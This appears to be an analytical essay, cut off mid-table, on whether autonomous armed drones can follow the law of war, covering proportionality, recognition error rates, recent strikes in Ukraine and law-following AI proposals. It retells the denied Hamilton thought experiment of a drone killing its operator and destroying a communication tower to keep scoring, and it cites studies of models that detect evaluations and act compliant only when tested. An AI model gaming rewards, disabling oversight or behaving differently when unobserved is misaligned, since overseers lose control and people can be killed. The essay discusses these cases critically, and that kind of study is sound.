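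The best-known illustration of a badly designed penalty is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a London conference in 2023. In his story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator refused permission to attack, the drone killed the operator, who was preventing it from scoring. The trainers then began deducting points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

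None of this happened, even in a simulation. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such test and that Hamilton said he had misspoken about a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he considered the outcome plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where the thought experiment came from. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave.

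The example shows that each point deduction covers one way of silencing the operator but leaves the drone's reason for doing so in place. A governor would have blocked both attacks, because no order authorized attacking the operator or the tower. Holding fire whenever the link is down would also have removed the motive, because the drone could not have scored points after destroying the tower.

### No agreed number for "excessive"

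Software that can veto an attack can enforce only rules that somebody has written. To enforce proportionality, it needs a value for p, which neither the treaty nor military practice provides.

According to R. Scott Adams, many states objected to the word "proportionality" during the treaty's drafting because it suggested a precise balance between harm and advantage, and the articles that contain the rule do not use it. Lawyers still disagree about what the rule means. In 2007, Wright attended a course for US Army lawyers and asked a panel what counted as "excessive". The answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable.

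The committee reviewing NATO's campaign found the principle of proportionality easy to state but hard to apply, because applying it means comparing unlike things. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. Commanders from different countries might also disagree in close cases. The committee proposed judging attacks by the standard of a "reasonable military commander", which allows for a range of answers.

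*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how wide that range is by asking experts in law and ethics, military officers and members of the public how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in wartime scenarios. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but their judgements did not converge. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient linking military value to permitted deaths, "but they couldn't".

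That coefficient is p. The study used only two scenarios, so it cannot show how often experts would disagree across a whole war. It is still strong evidence that a programmer could not obtain p by asking the people best qualified to know it.

*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* describes more sophisticated software that combines neural networks with fuzzy logic, which treats words such as "high" as matters of degree. This can avoid a sudden jump from "acceptable" to "excessive" at a particular number of deaths, but somebody still has to decide how many deaths count as high.

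"Feasible" is just as hard to define. A drone might circle for ten minutes or an hour to check a target. It might fly lower for a better view and risk being shot down. The NATO committee's list of unresolved questions includes how much danger to their own forces commanders must accept in order to spare civilians. The question is easier with an uncrewed aircraft because no one is on board, but the commander still has to decide how many drones to risk for a better look at a target.

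Armed forces sometimes set numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes thresholds that the legal scholar Gregory McNeal reconstructed from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US strike with 30 expected civilian deaths counted as high-collateral and needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure was reportedly 35 for urban strikes. These thresholds determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful.

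A veto layer could use a number in the same way, holding fire when the number exceeds a threshold and referring the strike to a person. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggests something similar in an article published by Worldcrunch. Software that can explain its output would display figures such as expected civilian casualties, and people would weigh them. Because both arrangements leave the value judgement to a person, neither can approve a strike while the patrol drone's link is down.

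### Arkin's reply: compare the machine with soldiers

People also apply these vague words badly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he thinks they should be required to do that, not to be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or desire for revenge. It also need not ignore information that contradicts its existing beliefs, as people tend to do under stress.

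Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army surgeon general's office. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment.

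This is a good reason to doubt that a human in charge guarantees restraint, but it applies less well to the patrol drone. The troops in the survey were on the ground among people who might kill them, whereas someone flying a drone from a distant base, like the robot, has no need to shoot in self-defence. Arkin cites cases of abuse and "numbed killing" by remote operators, so distance does not guarantee restraint either. But the main advantage claimed for the robot, that it can wait before shooting, applies to any uncrewed aircraft, including one with a human choosing its targets.

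The comparison also doesn't give a value for p. A machine that stays calm but has the wrong ratio will apply that ratio to every truck on the road. In work summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication*, Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock question how useful comparisons between humans and AI are for deciding what the law of targeting requires. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes the opposite assumption, that machines can never comply because they lack human understanding and compassion.

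In the same article, Arkin says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. The unfinished work he lists includes translating the law into a form machines can use and telling combatants from non-combatants.

### Omand's reply: let commanders set the weights

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission on drones in 2014. It concluded that, with the machine learning of the time, nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Omand has since changed his mind. In June 2026 remarks published by Engelsberg Ideas as *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he argues that commanders could assign weights to military effect, civilian harm, confidence and time pressure, and the AI would then choose the best balance.

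On this view, the lack of an agreed number matters less, because commanders already make the trade-off and would only have to write it down as weights. The system would log the weights so investigators could examine them later, which is hard to do with a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire. If the machine got it wrong, the commander who set the weights would be accountable. Omand does not regard the machine as a moral agent, and accepts that a crowded city is a harder setting than the sea.

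The record would be a real improvement because it would show whether a commander had let the drone accept 20 civilian deaths to destroy an ordinary truck. A court could then ask whether any reasonable commander would have done the same. But investigators would need more than the weights, because even with faultless weights, a strike might kill a family behind the truck that the camera had missed. They would also need the images, the estimated casualties and the advantage score for every decision.

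Writing down a weight does not make it lawful either. Suppose a commander values a truck at 10 points and each civilian death at minus 4. The system will allow a strike expected to kill two civilians and block one expected to kill three. The log is proof that the commander chose these weights, but not that two deaths would be proportionate. Weights set before take-off can also go out of date during the patrol, just as a map of permissions can.

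Omand's scheme has another weakness that the veto avoids. Because the scheme balances weights, it treats civilian deaths as a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. That suits proportionality but not distinction, which allows no trade-off. The weights would have to operate within absolute prohibitions, as the necessity grades do in the ethical governor.

Omand expects such systems to make fewer errors than people, but cites no trial in which one did. He changed his mind because of advances in generative AI, but whether such models can interpret the law is a separate question from whether commanders can choose the right weights. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computed results could crowd out judgement about the particular case and make civilian harm seem normal, effects that would not show up in any log.

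### Setting the limit low

Software cannot compute the correct line between acceptable and excessive harm, because nobody has agreed where that line is. But a veto layer can keep a drone well on the acceptable side. If reasonable commanders' limits for destroying a particular target range from two to ten civilian deaths, a drone with a limit of one stays within what all of them would allow.

The ceiling on expected civilian deaths has to fall with the value of the target, since even one death is excessive if the attack achieves almost nothing. If the ceiling is zero, there is no need to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Kwik and colleagues note that software can skip the proportionality test where no civilian harm is expected. It would still have to predict correctly that nobody was in the blast area, which depends on perception.

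A patrol drone with a ceiling of zero could attack a tank on an evacuated road. It would not attack the truck beside the market even if the enemy's commanding general were in it, though many reasonable commanders might approve that strike. An army that wants to keep the option of such a strike has to refer the decision to a person.

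## Telling protected people and objects from lawful targets

A ceiling of zero civilian deaths protects people only if the drone detects them. Most of the other rules in a veto layer also depend on a label, such as "tank", "ambulance" or "person", that recognition software attaches to part of an image. The veto layer uses the label alone, so it cannot detect a wrong one.

### From pixels to a label

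A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A recognition model passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones to combinations of features, such as a row of wheels or a turret. Engineers train the model on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. They adjust the model until its own boxes and names match the human ones.

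For each object, the model produces a box and a raw score for every label on its list. A common formula then turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to one. If the raw scores are 4 for "truck", 1 for "tank" and 0.5 for "bus", the confidence score for "truck" is

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰·⁵) = 54.6 ÷ 59.0 ≈ 0.93

This formula divides a total score of one among the listed labels. If none of them is for a combine harvester, the model may label a harvester as a truck or a tank, possibly with a high score. Designers can add a "none of these" label or score each label separately, but the model still learns what counts as "none of these" from examples that people chose.

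A label with a score of 0.93 may have more or less than a 93 per cent chance of being right. Engineers can check by collecting all the objects that scored about 0.93 and counting how many the model labelled correctly. If it labelled about 93 per cent of them correctly, scores near 0.93 are well calibrated for those images. The scores may still be badly calibrated over different terrain or in different weather, and the drone cannot repeat the check in flight because it has no correct labels to compare with its own.

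Any rule that depends on a label can fail when the label is wrong or missing, even if the veto layer applies the rule correctly. For example, "Attack only tanks" permits a strike on a tractor that the model has labelled a tank, and "Never fire within 50 metres of a person" permits a strike beside somebody the model has missed.

A drone can mistake a harmless object for a tank, or fail to recognize a person or an ambulance. To make both errors less likely, it should require high confidence to label something a "tank" but only low confidence to label something a "person" or "ambulance", so that it spares whatever it is unsure about.

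### Two alarms in three

Suppose the patrol drone passes 1,000 vehicles in a day, ten of them military. Its detector finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others as military.

- Correct alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

The detector flags about 29 vehicles, of which about 20 are civilian. Its maker could still truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy, because the detector classified that share of all the vehicles correctly. If the drone attacks three of the flagged vehicles at random, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one is civilian.

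The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because civilian vehicles are so much more common. Statisticians call the share of military vehicles in the traffic the base rate. If b is the base rate, d the share of military vehicles the detector finds and f the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags, then

civilian share of alarms = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + d × b]

Raising the confidence threshold reduces f, but it also reduces d. The figures below are invented, though the pattern is typical.

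| Threshold | Military vehicles found, out of 10 | Civilian vehicles flagged, out of 990 | Civilian share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (d = 95%, f = 2%) | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Strict (d = 80%, f = 0.2%) | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Very strict (d = 50%, f = 0.01%) | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |

At the strictest setting, the drone rarely flags a civilian vehicle, but it misses half the military ones. Missing them is a military disadvantage, and it may be a serious one if they are on their way to shell a town. The presumption of civilian status has no numerical threshold, so it doesn't determine which setting in the table to use.

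Raising the threshold does not fix every error. Many towns in eastern Europe have an old tank on a plinth as a war memorial. The memorial should score very highly because it is a real tank, so a higher threshold will exclude blurred images of tractors long before it excludes the memorial. A map of known memorials would handle this case better.

Changing where the drone searches can make a bigger difference. On an evacuated stretch of front where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the loose setting produces 475 correct alarms and ten false ones, so 2 per cent of the alarms are for civilian vehicles. With the same detector on a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is military, 95 per cent of the alarms are for civilian vehicles. Halving the detector's false alarms on the original road might take years of engineering, and about half of the alarms there would still be for civilian vehicles.

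A second look also helps if its errors are independent of the first look's. Requiring two independent alarms would cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, or 0.4 vehicles out of 990, and the drone would still find nine of the ten military vehicles. Successive frames from one camera aren't independent, because they share most of their errors. A heat camera or a view from the other side of the road is closer to independent, but takes more time and fuel.

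All of this assumes that d and f are known. Engineers measure them on test images, but both can change a great deal when the drone flies somewhere else.

### Why detectors do worse from the air

Much recognition software was first developed on photographs taken from the ground. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that such software performed worse on aerial images. The detector Cascade R-CNN scored 50 per cent lower on a set of drone images than on two standard sets of ground photographs, and Faster R-CNN scored 30 per cent lower on a set of very small human figures. The survey attributes the losses to altitude and camera characteristics. Both detectors date from the 2010s, and training on aerial images should recover some of the loss, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current software can do.

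The higher a drone flies, the fewer pixels its camera captures of each object, which makes protected people and objects harder to tell from lawful targets. For example, a camera that points straight down, with a 60-degree field of view and an image 4,000 pixels wide, covers about 3 centimetres of ground per pixel from a height of 100 metres and about 29 centimetres per pixel from 1,000 metres.

| Object | Pixels from 300 metres | Pixels from 3,000 metres |
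|---|---|---|
| Truck, 7 metres long | 81 | 8 |
| Red cross on a roof, 2 metres wide | 23 | 2 |
| Rifle, 1 metre long | 12 | 1 |
| Person from above, half a metre wide | 6 | Less than 1 |

A tenfold zoom would restore the values in the left-hand column at 3,000 metres, but the camera would then cover a strip only about 350 metres wide and miss the bus coming down the next road.

*Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (Chen, Bin and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of drone images for testing detectors. The images cover altitudes from 80 to 300 metres, camera angles from 0 to 75 degrees, all hours of the day, seven kinds of weather and 11 kinds of scene. The dataset records the conditions for each pair of images, so researchers can find out under which conditions a detector fails as well as how often. A commander could use such results to ground the drone in fog, for instance. But a patrol at several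 thousand metres would be far above the altitudes tested.

Recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds, is the important figure for a drone that has to hold fire near civilians. *AegisBench* (2026) measures how far recall falls when researchers add simulated disaster conditions to drone search-and-rescue images. If a detector finds 90 of 100 people in clear air and 60 in bad conditions, its recall has fallen by a third. A rescue team can fly over again if it misses somebody, but if an armed patrol misses somebody, the veto layer leaves that person out of its estimate of civilian deaths and may approve the strike.

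Unfamiliar terrain is another cause of error. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes models as brittle, meaning that their performance can drop quickly outside the conditions of their training, even when the change would seem irrelevant to a person. For example, a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. The paper also describes how engineers might train a weapon on images from many climates but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The repeated adjustments then fit it to Europe and make it less accurate in other places, even those included in its training data.

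Military vehicles are harder for detectors to learn than cars, partly because there are fewer public images of them. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) compares eight off-the-shelf detectors on military vehicles seen from the air and from the ground, and calls the task a "considerable challenge". It lists several remedies, including collecting more military images, generating synthetic ones and using training methods that need only a few examples.

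Armies also camouflage their vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests recognition on 303 photographs of camouflaged military vehicles: 93 under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against more than one kind of sensor. Identifying the type of vehicle in these images is harder than finding the vehicle, because the camouflage covers the details that distinguish one type from another. Since every vehicle in the set is military, the test does not measure how often the software would mistake a hay wagon under a tarpaulin for a tank under a net.

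A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, produces the opposite error. Additional Protocol I expressly allows camouflage and decoys as ruses of war. Ten good decoys among the 1,000 vehicles would add nine or ten alarms at the loose setting, and a stricter threshold would not remove them if they looked enough like real tanks. Striking a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon, but striking one near houses could kill people for no military gain, even though the drone's software would have calculated the advantage of destroying a real tank.

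### What an image leaves out

Better cameras and more training data can reduce all these errors. They help much less when the legal status of a person or object depends on conduct or intent, as it often does.

Training images limit what a model can learn about who is a lawful target, because the people who label them know only what the pictures show. An annotator can mark a man as "standing", "carrying a long object" or "in uniform", but can't mark him as "taking a direct part in hostilities" without knowing what he is doing and for whom. Engineers could instead train the model on records of past strikes, but it would then learn whom commanders had attacked, including by mistake, and would repeat their mistakes.

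A man digging beside a road in the Delta Corridor at night may be burying a mine, or he may be clearing an irrigation ditch, which farmers often do at night when it's their turn for the water. A perfect detector would report "man, digging". Video could add that he put something in the hole and covered it up. An experienced analyst might then be fairly sure he was laying a mine, especially with a report that fighters had mined the same road the week before, but that information is not in the image. If only one in 1,000 men who dig by that road is laying a mine, 95 per cent of the alarms from a mine-laying detector with the error rates used above would be false.

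Some conduct is easier to see. A firing howitzer is a military objective on almost any view, and a heat camera will pick up the flash. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI weapon patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for hostile fire and shoot back, or recommend doing so. The patrol drone runs that risk whenever a rival's fighter pilot fires past it to make it leave.

The law provides signs to identify some protected things. Hospitals and ambulances may carry a red cross or red crescent, cultural sites a blue and white shield, and dams three orange circles. Software can learn to recognize these signs much more easily than intent, provided the drone flies low enough for its camera to make them out. Designers must treat a sign as evidence of protection, but they must not treat a missing sign as evidence that a target is lawful, because an unmarked hospital is still protected.

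A drone might also test somebody's intentions by broadcasting a warning and watching the response, as soldiers at checkpoints do with approaching cars. If the person stops and raises their hands, that is useful evidence that they should be spared. Running is very weak evidence that they are a lawful target, because frightened people and people who don't understand the language also run.

Azhnyuk, who is developing AI weapons in Ukraine, argues in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a computer-guided system can be "more perceptive" than a human and see a target sooner. That may well be true of a tank in a tree line, but seeing a man by a ditch sooner does not help anyone find out what he is burying.

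### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

The petrol station strike of 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of a drone apparently choosing its own target and killing civilians. It followed several weeks of warnings. Ukraine said Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, that carried only a camera and a computer. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using the autonomous version in large numbers.

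Three days later, about six drones flew into the city without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which summarises the New York Times investigation of 24 August. One drone missed the station, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died of their injuries.

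Investigators reconstructed the flight from wreckage. The table follows another summary of the investigation, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which separates the findings from the explanation fairly clearly.

| What people found | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| The drones had video cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them at the end |
| Two recovered drones each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer on sale to the public | The drones could analyse images on board |
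| An unencrypted module held images of the terrain | The drones found their way by comparing the ground with those images |
| Code on the module showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | The software picked the final target by category |
| One drone exploded against a building close to the petrol station | It was heading for the propane tanks |

The evidence for the first inference is strong. A drone with no antenna and no transmissions could still trail a fibre-optic cable, but none of the accounts mentions one. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product and said it does not sell them in Russia.

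The last inference is the weakest. Code that lists target categories shows only what a drone could do, and the summaries mention no record of what the software detected in the final seconds. A drone flying towards a stored position could also have hit the building. Meduza adds that the reporters photographed two other wrecks, and that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Ukrainians behind the account had good access to the evidence, but Ukraine is a party to the war. Their account is still the most likely explanation, because many of the findings fit it and no one has offered a better one.

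Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

If the account is right, better recognition would probably not have saved the three people. The software found roughly what it was looking for, but the aircraft then failed to get round a building. The more important failures came earlier, when people decided what the drone should look for and where.

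Propane tanks at a petrol station are civilian objects unless they are serving a military purpose, and none of the accounts suggests that anybody had checked. An order to attack only objects that are military by nature would have kept "propane tank" off the list of targets. A no-fire area around the flats, with a margin that allowed for a miss, would also have prevented the strike, regardless of what the software recognised. If a drone may miss by 100 metres and its fragments can kill at 50, the margin has to be at least 150 metres, plus any error in the drone's position. With margins that wide, few petrol stations in a city would be outside every no-fire area.

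A radio link might not have prevented the attack. An operator watching the video might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away, but might also have flown into the tanks while people sheltered next door. A veto layer loaded with the same orders would have approved the attack.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is a problem for a criminal court, which has to prove intent, but less of one for judging the attack. Someone decided to send an explosive drone into a city to look for gas tanks, and that decision was already bad before the drone took off. But no constraint described so far would stop an owner who wants to hit civilian petrol stations, because the owner writes the constraints.

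People in Zaporizhzhia have since tried to hide the tanks at petrol stations behind plastic sheets hung at different angles to confuse the drones' cameras, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. If the sheets work, it will be because of the same brittleness that makes such weapons dangerous.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine appears to have used autonomous weapons against people two years earlier. At a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near the front line. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that ten quadcopters flew to an area in an autonomous setting called "Terminator Mode", with no link and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found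 "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The only source is a drone maker, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account. Ukraine's official rules forbid leaving the final stage of an attack to AI.

If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones did not distinguish between people at all. The people who launched them made that distinction when they chose the area. Limiting where a drone attacks can spare civilians, but it cannot spare a soldier in that area who is wounded or trying to surrender. The inspection could not make up for this, because a pilot who arrives later can count bodies but cannot see whether one of the men had his hands up.

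According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons may leave no operator logs or video behind, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful. An owner could partly solve this by having the drone store its images and send them by radio just before impact, if jamming doesn't prevent it, or by having a second drone film the attack.

Ukraine has continued to experiment with systems that select targets independently. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing them in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Weapons with some AI guidance are already in use on a large scale. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in three months, most of them using AI guidance and targeting. "AI targeting" can mean that software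 follows a target a person has picked, so the figure does not show how many Hornets selected their own targets. If 5,000 did so every three months, even a 1% error rate would mean 50 wrong targets in that time.

### The defence ministry's trials

In September 2026 Ukraine ran its first large trial of automatic guidance with the same scenario and criteria for every manufacturer. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, sets out the conditions. Brave1 is the government's defence technology cluster. Seven companies took part, with multirotor drones able to carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to:

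1. fly 2 km;
2. detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away;
3. hit the vehicle while the pilot's hands were off the controls.

Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. It said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to strike.

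This test is sensible for a weapon whose operator picks the target. Most of Ukraine's AI guidance takes over only in the last seconds, when jamming tends to cut the link. Without that guidance, a drone that loses contact may come down anywhere. The people killed in Zaporizhzhia died because a drone missed, so guidance that reliably hits the chosen vehicle protects bystanders as well as saving weapons.

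The trial did not measure distinction. The ministry's conditions mention only one vehicle, which was a valid target on every run, and no civilian traffic, decoys or people. A drone that attacked the first vehicle it detected, of any kind, could have passed with three hits out of three. The trial measured d, the chance of finding and hitting a military vehicle, but not f, and three attempts are too few to estimate d precisely. The conditions don't mention jamming, bad weather or camouflage either, and no team had to show that its drone could break off an attack after locking on.

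The ministry could use the same range to test distinction. It could send the armoured vehicle down the track with a tractor, a bus and an ambulance, and fail any team whose drone attacked one of those three. Some runs would include no military vehicle. To pass these, a drone would have to fly its 2 km, find nothing it was allowed to hit, and return with its warhead.

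## General-purpose AI models as interpreters of the law

A detector can only choose among the labels its engineers gave it, and a veto layer can only apply the rules its programmers wrote. A general-purpose AI model is a large model trained for many tasks. The best known are language models, which take in and produce text, and many now accept images too. In principle, an officer could give such a model the camera's view, the relevant articles of the law and the day's rules of engagement in ordinary language, and ask whether the drone may fire. The model might handle situations that no programmer had listed.

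A rule against firing at anyone without a weapon in hand may not protect the wounded man beside the truck. If his rifle hangs from a sling, it will still be across his chest when he collapses, and software may well record him as armed. A programmer could add an exception for slings, and then another for a man who drops his rifle and crawls towards a machine gun on the truck, since he may still be a lawful target. The list of exceptions has no obvious end. A general-purpose model could instead work from the wording of Article 41, which protects people who are out of the fight. Its training text contains a great deal about slings, wounds and machine guns, so it has some chance of telling the two men apart.

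The drawback is that a language model can give different answers to the same question. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, showed a model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that a missing cyclist had been riding a red one. In response to one query, the model said the bicycle was irrelevant to the search. When given the same picture and wording again, it said the bicycle was relevant despite the difference. A fixed rule can be crude, but it always gives the same result for the same input.

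### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Legal scholars have tended to imagine law-abiding computers as machines with a few legal rules translated into code, much like the ethical governor. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, think this is out of date, because current models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They propose that designers make AI agents follow the law as a whole. They define an AI agent as a system that can do any task a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert. The agent should serve its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. It would look up the applicable law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

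O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that serves their principals' interests. A competent henchman still avoids many crimes, because lawsuits and scandals would hurt its principal, but it has no reason to avoid a crime that nobody will detect. They don't expect the market to produce law-following agents by itself, because some customers will want henchmen. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of a legal person.

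O'Keefe and colleagues consider the case for designing AI agents to follow the law strongest where agents exercise government power. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of fear of prison or disgrace, or because they think it is wrong. An AI agent has no such reason to refuse unless its designers build one in. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy, since immunity often protects officials and the state. A government staffed largely by agents that obey unlawful orders could therefore do things that human staff would have refused. For high-stakes roles, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that whoever wants to deploy an agent should first have to show that it follows the law.

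They are unsure which laws the agents should follow, though they prioritize the core of criminal and constitutional law over niche rules. They accept that an agent might sometimes be allowed to do something that may turn out to be illegal.

More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few of them disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees. But some feared that giving duties to the agent would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought duties without rights were unworkable, because a fair hearing might require rights such as appeal. Some also worried that people would resent agents that never break a rule, as they resent automatic enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.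 Designers would also have to choose whether agents read a law literally or in light of its purpose.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) centres its critique on the choice between following the letter of a rule and following its purpose. An agent trained to satisfy the letter of a rule may look for the nearest act that the wording allows. Given the order "Do not fire within 300 metres of the market", it might wait until the truck is 301 metres away and fire while shoppers are walking past. An agent that follows the purpose of the rule would hold fire, but it has to judge what the rule is for. This brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by relying on law.

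Hernandez Delgado considers the legal side workable, because an AI agent could have duties without being a legal person, as certain investment funds already do in Spain and Britain. The problem is technical. Experiments published in 2024 found that capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to pass it, so an agent might appear law-abiding in tests and behave differently in use. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance". The proposed remedies are a benchmark that tests whether legal compliance varies with context, training intended to make lawful conduct part of the model's self-concept, and monitoring after deployment.

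Monitoring is a poor safeguard for a patrol drone because jamming can cut the link. Nobody can then watch the model's decisions until the drone returns, and the model can detect from the lost signal that nobody is watching.

### How far the proposal carries over to a weapon

Rules written by an owner who wants to strike civilian petrol stations cannot restrain that owner, but a weapon that refused unlawful orders could in theory. If the model were told to search a city for propane tanks, it could refuse because nothing suggested that the tanks served a military purpose.

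In practice, requiring the use of law-following agents depends on someone having authority over their owner. A court or parliament may be able to force a ministry to use them at home, but nobody has comparable power over a state at war. An army that holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Built-in refusal could help a government that wants to comply and is worried about a rogue officer or a careless unit, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted to carry out an unlawful attack.

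O'Keefe and colleagues wrote about agents that work through computers and deliberately excluded robots. An office agent that is unsure of the law can search for it or ask a lawyer, while a drone without a communications link has only the information it carries. The text of the Geneva Conventions takes up very little memory, so the drone can easily look up a rule, but it usually lacks the facts needed to apply it, such as who is in a truck and why they are there.

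The workshop's case study on the law of war raises further difficulties. Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, and states often treat direct participation in hostilities as largely undefinable. A weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target may also leave friendly troops exposed. And IHL mostly regulates how people use weapons, whereas the law-following AI proposal would regulate their design, though there are precedents for banning designs, such as the bans on biological and poisoned weapons. Lawfare concludes that the proposal fits best where restrictions on use cannot ensure compliance by themselves, as may happen with a model whose workings are opaque and whose errors are systematic. An armed drone patrolling over market towns without a communications link is arguably such a case, though having it hold fire would be simpler.

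Placing duties on the machine also conflicts with the expert group's text, under which IHL binds people and states, not machines. A government could avoid that conflict by requiring that the machine be built to refuse unlawful orders, while leaving the legal duty with the commander.

### Civilian targets in a simulated war

All of this assumes that a model would choose lawful targets. Drinkall tested this in October 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were released in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, so all three are now well behind the best models.

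In each simulation, a single model ran all six unnamed countries in an air war. On each of 14 turns, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the strikes were against military targets, five against "dual-use" targets with both civilian and military functions, such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

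The benchmark counts strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. It also gives each target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. The figure is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
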